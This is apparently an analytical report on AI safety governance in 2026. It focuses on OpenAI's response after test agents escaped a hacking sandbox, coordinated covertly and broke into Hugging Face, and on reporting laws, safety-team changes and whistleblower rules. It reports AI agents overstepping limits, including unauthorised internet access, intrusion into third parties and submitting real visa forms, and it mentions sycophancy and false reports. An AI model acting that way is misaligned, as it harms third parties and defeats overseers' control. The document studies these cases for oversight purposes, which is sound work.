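For a model with High cyber capability, the framework also requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". It is unclear whether a test run counts as deployment, and the most serious incident of 2026 happened during a test.

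### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to solve hacking problems inside a closed environment, but they got out, searched for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have them. Most of this activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

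| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision to stop the runs |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
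| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen credentials that Hugging Face had also traced | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face; it told the public on 21 July |

The decision on 27 June came two weeks before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so the on-call staff may have thought the test was working. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

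In July, staff treated the compromised server as a security fault, so they closed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board, which an internal team had seen in May, or understand why communication between agents mattered. As with the sycophantic ChatGPT update, some employees had noticed the behaviour, but the people making the decision apparently did not have the full warning.

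Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alert about separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems eventually led OpenAI to discover that its model was responsible. The two companies connected the incidents by comparing the stolen credentials. Identifying the model might have taken much longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend.

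OpenAI then disclosed a good deal, though in stages. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. A week later it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into a small number of accounts on other services. The earlier alerts and the on-call advice appear in the technical report. OpenAI may not have connected the alerts to the break-in by 21 July, so the omission may not have been deliberate. But outsiders who relied on the first announcement would have thought the company responded faster than it did.

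The Safety Advisory Group's formal role came late. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to present its findings to the group and to the board's Safety and Security Committee after completing its review. The staff on duty needed an instruction about when to stop a test. A wider framework would not have helped here, because cybersecurity was already a tracked category.

### Other tests that went wrong

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems by 10 August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

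The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October show why it can be hard to decide who should deal with such a case. The model got stuck because the practice form was broken, an error that engineers can fix. But the broken form doesn't explain why the model turned to a real government website, and making it less inclined to improvise is a job for the people who train it.

Sometimes the first person to notice a model misbehaving works for neither the developer nor the victim. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. In Meta's incident, an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, and a model that Meta was developing reached the internet and hacked a third party's system, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A response plan is of limited use in such cases unless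 the developer's contracts require testers to report quickly.

### What companies must report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
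- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to bring out that behaviour

The first three kinds require actual harm. Only the fourth works as an early warning, and its conditions are narrow. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the kinds that require an injury, and the damage would be hard to call catastrophic. Breaking out of a test environment also isn't necessarily the same as deceiving the developer.

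The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face.

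*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by three US government agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set, even if no harm results. The agencies ask companies to notify affected parties and the government and to share information publicly, but all of this is voluntary.

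| Signal | California | EU | US agencies (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot falsely claims to have reported a danger; nobody is hurt | No | No | Probably not |
| Agent submits real visa forms during a test | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Agents break into another company during a test | No, according to state officials | OpenAI notified the authorities | Yes |
| Chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably not | Yes, if the link is clear enough | Probably not |

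Neither law clearly covers a false report or a failed escape attempt that harms nobody. Sycophancy would count in Europe only once it had seriously harmed someone, and would hardly count at all in California. GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the more serious cases, because even the EU does not require them. Finally, it recommends better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and Hugging Face's difficulty in identifying the intruder is a good argument for this.

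Developers run models millions of times, so if they had to report every attempted shortcut, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. Companies might also look less carefully for behaviour that they would have to disclose. A threshold such as the agencies' word "significant" would help reduce the number of reports, though someone would have to define it. To address the disincentive to look, GovAI proposes trials of safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

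Congress has considered a narrower duty. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of events, and only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in happened during structured testing, so the rule would probably not have covered it. The bill was drafted before the break-in became public, which may explain the gap.

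The White House has gone further in its statements. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the administration's new AI task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a Defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Anthropic had reported the visa applications to the government before any such process existed.

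### OpenAI's new rules for responders

OpenAI concluded from the break-in that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is therefore adding a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set severity levels and specify which teams must take part and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If the rule on restarts had existed in early July, someone with explicit authority would have had to approve resuming the hacking tests, and might have asked what the agents had been doing on the server.

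The planned triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. These all suit agents better than chatbots, so an employee worried that ChatGPT flatters people or lies to them about its work would probably still have to rely on the plan's general procedures.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. It says that before the break-in it concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity, automated reviewers and investigators examine anything suspicious, and people respond to what remains.

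In the technical report, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but staff had received a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. The more important change is probably the rule that responders should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the same staff would have been expected to stop the test if the system had classed the alert as a likely violation of a critical boundary.

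On 18 November, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards, which it divides into three stages: research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A fast switch would have saved little time in June, when the delay came from deciding whether to use it. The automatic stop is more useful because it removes that decision in one easily recognised case.

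OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines for that documentation include investigating misalignment incidents. Developers would then treat even an incident that did little damage as evidence about the next model.

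### Outside assessors

A company's staff may miss a warning sign or fail to persuade anyone that it matters. One remedy is to let outsiders look for these signs themselves. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

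Their work suits the failures of the summer well. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including cases the company's own tests and monitors missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

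NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but argues that the company has retreated from Altman's promise.

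Two of the restrictions would have mattered in July. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of these. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer told an assessor that on-call staff had let a suspicious test continue, the assessor might be unable to publish that. Apollo could at least disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

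Transluce will give the board's Safety and Security Committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the published version, and can take disputes to the committee directly. Few employees have such a route to people who can overrule the company's executives. However, the first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use. Transluce will examine tests for deception and manipulation, but none of the four has been specifically assigned to find out how ChatGPT treats its users.

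## Have safety teams' mandates in fact narrowed?

The outside assessors concentrate on other questions, so OpenAI's own staff still have to find out how ChatGPT treats its users. The company has closed or reorganised several safety teams since 2024, but most of them worked on catastrophic or long-term risks, and its work on users' mental health grew over the same period. The closures are therefore weak evidence that fewer people now study how ChatGPT treats its users. There is more reason to worry about how independent safety staff are, whichever harms they work on.

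### What would count as narrowing

A company can narrow a safety team's mandate by taking problems away from it, cutting the staff who work on them, or giving those staff less say over releases. If catastrophic risks have crowded out everyday harms, the losses should fall mainly on people who work on harms outside the framework. Suppose U people work on untracked harms and T people on tracked ones. The share working on untracked harms is

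U / (U + T)

A company that halves both groups has weakened its safety work but left this share unchanged.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on news of teams closing and leaders resigning, which is weaker evidence than a head count. If a company replaces a leader who resigns and the team carries on, the mandate hasn't changed. Journalists also write more about people who leave in protest than about those who move quietly from one safety job to another.

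### OpenAI's closed and merged teams

Most of the dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and from Gizmodo, which both list changes in OpenAI's safety leadership.

| Date | What happened | Subject of the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after both its leaders left | Controlling AI systems much more capable than people |
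| September 2024 | OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team | Promoting the company's mission |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | Preparing the company and society for very capable AI |
| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone left | How models should respond to users in distress |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and moved its staff to other teams | Promoting the company's mission |
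| July 2026 | OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left | Most safety work, including tests for tracked risks |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this | Tracked risks |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year | Ethics |

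Superalignment was the largest commitment on the list. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing the company's priorities, but his team worked on future systems, not on flattery or companionship.

A rough head count from August 2024 also concerns long-term risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people to about 16 working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thought those who left had given up individually rather than coordinated their exits.

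Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and was estimating from outside it, so his numbers may be off. If they are about right, they count against the idea that safety work shifted away from everyday harms. For example, if the AGI safety staff are treated as the tracked group and a hypothetical ten people worked on untracked harms throughout, the untracked share would have risen from 10/40 (25%) to 10/26 (38%).

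The closure of AGI Readiness is somewhat better evidence of narrowing, because the team's remit was broad. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes it as working on policies to help society at large as well as the company. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher and close colleague of Brundage, then resigned too. She told colleagues in a message that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year" (quoted in Futurism, *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*). A team with such a broad remit might have noticed problems that tests of a single model would miss. But it was a policy team, so closing it probably removed no direct check on how a chatbot treated its users.

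Accounts differ on whether Mission Alignment was a safety team. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix says the team explained that mission to employees and the public, and was also supposed to make sure the company's internal operations were consistent with it.

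That last task could have given someone a reason to object to a product that made users dependent. But the team had only seven people, and all of them stayed at OpenAI at first. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026. OpenAI lost a group whose job included asking awkward questions, but it probably lost very little capacity for testing models.

### The people who worked on users' distress

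Vallone's departure is more relevant to untracked harms than any of the closures. The Decoder reports that she founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and spent her last year there leading research on how models should respond to emotional dependence and signs of mental illness. News of her departure came in November 2025, weeks after OpenAI's mental health update. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* described the team working on mental health as "bleeding talent".

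But the work continued after she left. In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced its partnership with the American Psychological Association, released ChatGPT for Teens and published its mental health benchmark, so it is unlikely to have abandoned the problem. The results were mixed, as the dispute over the teenage version showed, but that does not mean the mandate had narrowed.

OpenAI had also put Fidji Simo in charge of its mental health initiative, Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025. Simo was the company's second-in-command and ran almost everything outside research and computing infrastructure, so staff on the initiative had a route to someone who could delay a product. She was also responsible for the success of those products, which gave her a reason not to delay them.

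Simo took medical leave and then left her post in July 2026, though she remains an adviser. Neither The Next Web nor Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names anyone who took over the initiative. A mandate that depends on one executive's interest can lapse when that person leaves, even if nobody decides to end it.

More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, and they are often the first evidence cited that safety teams' mandates have grown. They greatly increased the expertise available to the company, but they were outside advisers. They could tell OpenAI that an answer was harmful, but its executives still decided what to release, so the number of experts is better evidence of effort than of authority.

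Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist outside OpenAI's safety teams, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she argued that users had entrusted the company with an unprecedented "archive of human candor" and compared its path to Facebook's. No safety framework tracks the use of people's confidences to sell advertising. Her resignation is not evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI had a mandate to consider the problem, but she evidently thought she could press the point better by writing in the New York Times than by staying.

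### Safety staff under a research chief

The July 2026 merger changed who OpenAI's safety staff report to. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, told employees that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

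Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 gives this some support, because a safety researcher who had helped choose the training rewards might have prevented the fault before the model was finished.

According to The Next Web, critics argued instead that a safety team inside a research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Glaese is responsible for both getting research done and keeping it safe. When the two conflict, a safety lead who reports to her may find it harder to insist on a delay than one who reports directly to the chief executive.

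Both arguments may be right, because working alongside researchers helps most while a model is being trained, and independence matters most when someone has to recommend against releasing it. A company could have both by placing safety staff in research teams and giving a separate group the final review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does something like this for tracked risks, although the chief executive can overrule it.

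In the spring of 2025 OpenAI also consolidated its safety governance under that advisory group. This is one of the few changes that could have shifted authority towards tracked risks in particular, because the group's main written duties come from the Preparedness Framework. It could equally have helped other safety work, if the group used its new authority to ask about behaviour that the framework leaves out.

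### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

News outlets handled the denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin added the denial but left the original article in place, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

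The Financial Times wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Neither disputes that different people lead the work on different subjects under one head of safety. They may mainly disagree about whether specialists arranged this way still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to Constantin.

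Dividing the work lets someone who knows biology judge whether a model could help make a pathogen, which they are better placed to do than a generalist. It also gives each risk a named owner, who can't assume that a colleague is dealing with it. But some dangers span more than one specialty. In the Hugging Face break-in, skilled hacking mattered because the models had also ignored the limits of their test. A cybersecurity specialist might concentrate on the hacking and miss what it implied about the models' behaviour. Jain can connect the two, but she also oversees the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

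This case concerns the risks that OpenAI tracks, so it counts somewhat against the view that the company protects its catastrophic-risk staff at everyone else's expense. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI broke up the team with the clearest mandate soon after one of the risks it tracks had harmed another company. Even if OpenAI was right, the team lost its leader at a difficult moment. The post had already changed hands once while the company was revising the framework, when the previous head moved to a job on healthcare applications in early 2025.

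The three subjects OpenAI named match its three tracked categories. An employee worried about biological weapons now knows which leader to approach, but none of those leaders is an obvious contact for someone worried about flattery. This alone isn't evidence of a gap, because the spokesperson was answering a question about Preparedness and had no reason to list everyone else who reports to Jain.

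OpenAI was also preparing to go public. The Financial Times reported that the company described the change as streamlining. One source told Axios that the summer's executive departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Sales and operations executives left as well as safety staff, so a general reorganisation explains the timing at least as well as a campaign against safety would. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had cut safety procedures to release products faster.

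### Other companies

xAI's safety team gained a wider mandate when the company began recruiting staff for abuse and child safety after the scandal over sexualised images. The company's framework had left this area out. The expansion started from a very low base and came after the harm had happened.

Meta's internal messages show leaders overruling child safety staff in 2024. The messages are good evidence of how much authority those staff had then, but showing that it had shrunk would require similar evidence from earlier years. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in 2025, which widened its responsibilities on paper, but the addition doesn't show how many people would work on it.

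Anthropic has hired at least one specialist in everyday harms. Vallone joined its alignment team, which studies the risks that models pose, and reports to Leike, her former colleague at OpenAI. If she continues her earlier research at Anthropic, the same team may work on both chatbots that encourage dependence and models that resist control. That would make technical sense, since both problems concern what a model tends to do. But one hire is not enough evidence to establish how Anthropic divides the work.

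Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI. He wrote that he had constantly felt pressure to "set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon left in September, warning of human extinction. Resignations are a poor guide to which harms a company neglects, because people whose main fear is catastrophe also leave in protest.

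### The dismissals of October 2026

Safety staff who become afraid to speak can lose influence even if their teams don't change. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders and argued that their dismissal would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns.

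OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker, and safety researchers often need access to them. Achiam, who had left by then, agreed that these researchers should not be free to disclose whatever they like. But he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had mishandled, and that OpenAI had explained too little to justify a step as damaging as firing them. Most colleagues would probably understand the firings if the three had exposed a weakness in the company's defences. But if they had shared evidence of a safety problem with people who could help, colleagues might keep the next problem to themselves.

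### Robinson's case against the culture

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, doubts that a missing rule is the main problem. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

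OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", Robinson wrote in a passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He says the company releases something, then fixes what goes wrong. He thinks this approach will fail once AI agents can act on their own, and gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals. He thinks frontier labs should instead work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wants a new science of controlling autonomous agents, and doesn't believe particular regulations or new laws will be enough.

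Robinson knew the framework as well as anyone, so his view that rules are not the main problem deserves weight, though he had some reason to hold it because he helped write them. Some online commenters questioned the motives of people who denounce AI companies after making money from them, and wanted these critics to disclose their shares. That may be fair, but it has little bearing on whether launches are too rushed. Chen, who was still running OpenAI's research, had told Wired in July that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. If a team reviews twice as many releases without growing, it has half as much time for each.

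OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International reports that the company had also recently cancelled a new model because of safety problems found in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced models. These decisions show that OpenAI can hold back a launch. But they came after a summer of serious security failures, so they may reflect fear of another failure more than a lasting change in culture.

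His argument is mainly about catastrophe, and it doesn't fully apply to everyday harms. Trial and error works best when a company can quickly see a fault and reverse it, as OpenAI largely did with the sycophantic update. It works badly for a user already in crisis, or for dependence that develops over months without anyone complaining.

The layers of protection he recommends could help with both. If n independent checks each miss a fault with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is

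q^n

If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and they are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic update was not independent of the model's training, because both favoured flattery.

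## Does a place in the framework give staff more power to stop a launch?

OpenAI has to do more checks for a danger it tracks in its Preparedness Framework than for other harms. If a model may have crossed a threshold for a tracked danger, the people who want to release it must show that its safeguards are adequate, whereas an employee worried about an untracked harm usually has to persuade managers to wait. Tracking therefore gives staff an advantage, but the chief executive still decides whether to launch. In the best-known case of a tracked danger delaying a model, there is no sign that leaders wanted to release it sooner.

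### What tracking adds

| | Tracked danger | Untracked harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Compulsory for every covered model | Up to the company, which has promised some, such as tests for emotional reliance |
| Written reports | A Capabilities Report, plus a Safeguards Report if the model crosses a threshold | None under the framework |
| Advice to leaders | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI records its reasoning | No designated committee |
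| Bad results | OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release | Leaders may delay the launch, but OpenAI has published no pass mark |
| Board | A board committee can review the decision | The committee may hear about the problem if someone escalates it |
| Complaints | The employee can point to a broken commitment | The employee has to argue that the product is harmful |

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 may have narrowed this gap, depending on how much they test a chatbot's treatment of its users.

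For tracked dangers, OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, the company can ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review.

But the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so staff are more likely to win a restriction than a cancelled launch. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

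The standard for safeguards is vague too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An employee can insist that OpenAI produce a Safeguards Report, but can't point to a number that the report has to meet.

### The noncompliance clause

OpenAI's noncompliance clause gives every employee an explicit right to complain about "potential violations of this policy, or about its implementation". The company promises to track and investigate possible breaches and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates a report.

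Releasing a High model without a Safeguards Report would be a violation. "Implementation" is broader, and should cover a test that staff had to rush or a report that left out an awkward result. A complaint that OpenAI should be tracking another danger is much harder to fit under "implementation". An employee could argue that the company promised to review its categories when it learned significant new information, and that ignoring such information is poor implementation. That might work for a danger that meets all five of OpenAI's criteria, but it would probably fail for flattery or emotional dependence, because OpenAI can leave these out and still follow its policy.

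The clause doesn't require OpenAI to delay a launch either. The company sets no deadline for the investigation and doesn't promise to wait for the result, so an employee might be proved right only after the public is using the model.

Employees make these complaints under a separate policy. The framework links to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in which the company told staff they had a responsibility to report misconduct. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced it in January and is much broader. Staff and contractors can now report any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society, with no minimum number of victims. The examples include gaps in the launch process and misleading outputs that could cause harm. Under this policy, someone who disliked the sycophantic update of April 2025 would have had an obvious place to report it.

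The compliance team and relevant experts then review the concern to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or they may conclude that the right people have already decided. If the chief executive knew about a problem and chose to launch anyway, the review could end there. OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation.

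An employee who reports misconduct can expect more than one who raises a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, has an investigator interview those involved, and normally gives an update within 30 days. But the company lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and treats a breach as misconduct only if it is intentional or breaks the law. An accidental breach may therefore get only the informal review, which is hard to reconcile with the framework's promise to investigate. An employee worried about a harm the framework tracks has a firmer standard to cite, but may not get a better procedure.

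AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy offers no way to appeal, and AIWI doubted that its promises against retaliation could be enforced beyond what the law requires. At that time xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. Anthropic had published one on failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an Anthropic employee worried about an untracked harm would face much the same difficulty as under OpenAI's noncompliance clause.

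### Whom the law protects

Employees can also take a concern outside the company, but doing so can put their money at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

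California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, according to the text on FindLaw. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

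*Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that courts could read this to cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

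A specialist in companion chatbots might not be covered. Even if they were, the harm they know about would rarely count as catastrophic under the law's single-incident rule and casualty threshold. LawAI points out that foreseeing 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

An older California law gives all employees a second form of protection when they report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior. SB 53 makes this protection more useful by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. If OpenAI skipped a test that its framework for California required, any employee could report this to the attorney general. Covering a harm in the framework is therefore quite valuable to staff, because the state can act if the company breaks its promises about that harm.

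This might even help with manipulation, which OpenAI included in its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy European rules. But it's uncertain whether California's duty extends to commitments about risks that the state doesn't consider catastrophic. OpenAI has also set no tiers for manipulation, so it has made few specific commitments that it could violate.

SB 53 helps employees who sue over retaliation. The employee has to show that their disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. Judges can order a temporary remedy while the case continues. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

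However, protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, while using the channel requires only good faith. Someone who used it properly and then lost their anonymity might therefore have no claim under that section. The state's fine for retaliation is also at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", so the threat of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

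European law covers more people. In the EU appendix to its 2026 policy, OpenAI extends protection to contractors, suppliers, former employees and job applicants, among others. They can report possible breaches of EU law even if it is unclear how the law applies. They may also go to the media in limited circumstances, for example if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Because the AI Act covers serious harm to one person's health, a report about a chatbot is more likely to qualify than in California. The person reporting still has to connect the problem to a legal duty, and the appendix is of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

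The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would come closest to covering untracked harms. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of victims. A worker who won a case would get their job back and double their lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

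The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| Person and report | California | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biosecurity researcher warns that a model could help kill thousands | Yes, if the researcher is a covered employee | Probably, if the company has neglected its duties under the AI Act | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly |
| An engineer reports that the company skipped a test its legal framework requires | Yes | Probably | Only if this left a substantial danger or broke federal law |
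| A tester reports that a chatbot encourages delusions | Only if this appears to break a law | Possibly | Probably, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| An outside contractor makes one of these reports | Probably not | As for an employee | As for an employee |

Republican and Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed it. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in committee in June 2026. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the pending proposals.

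### The Astra pause

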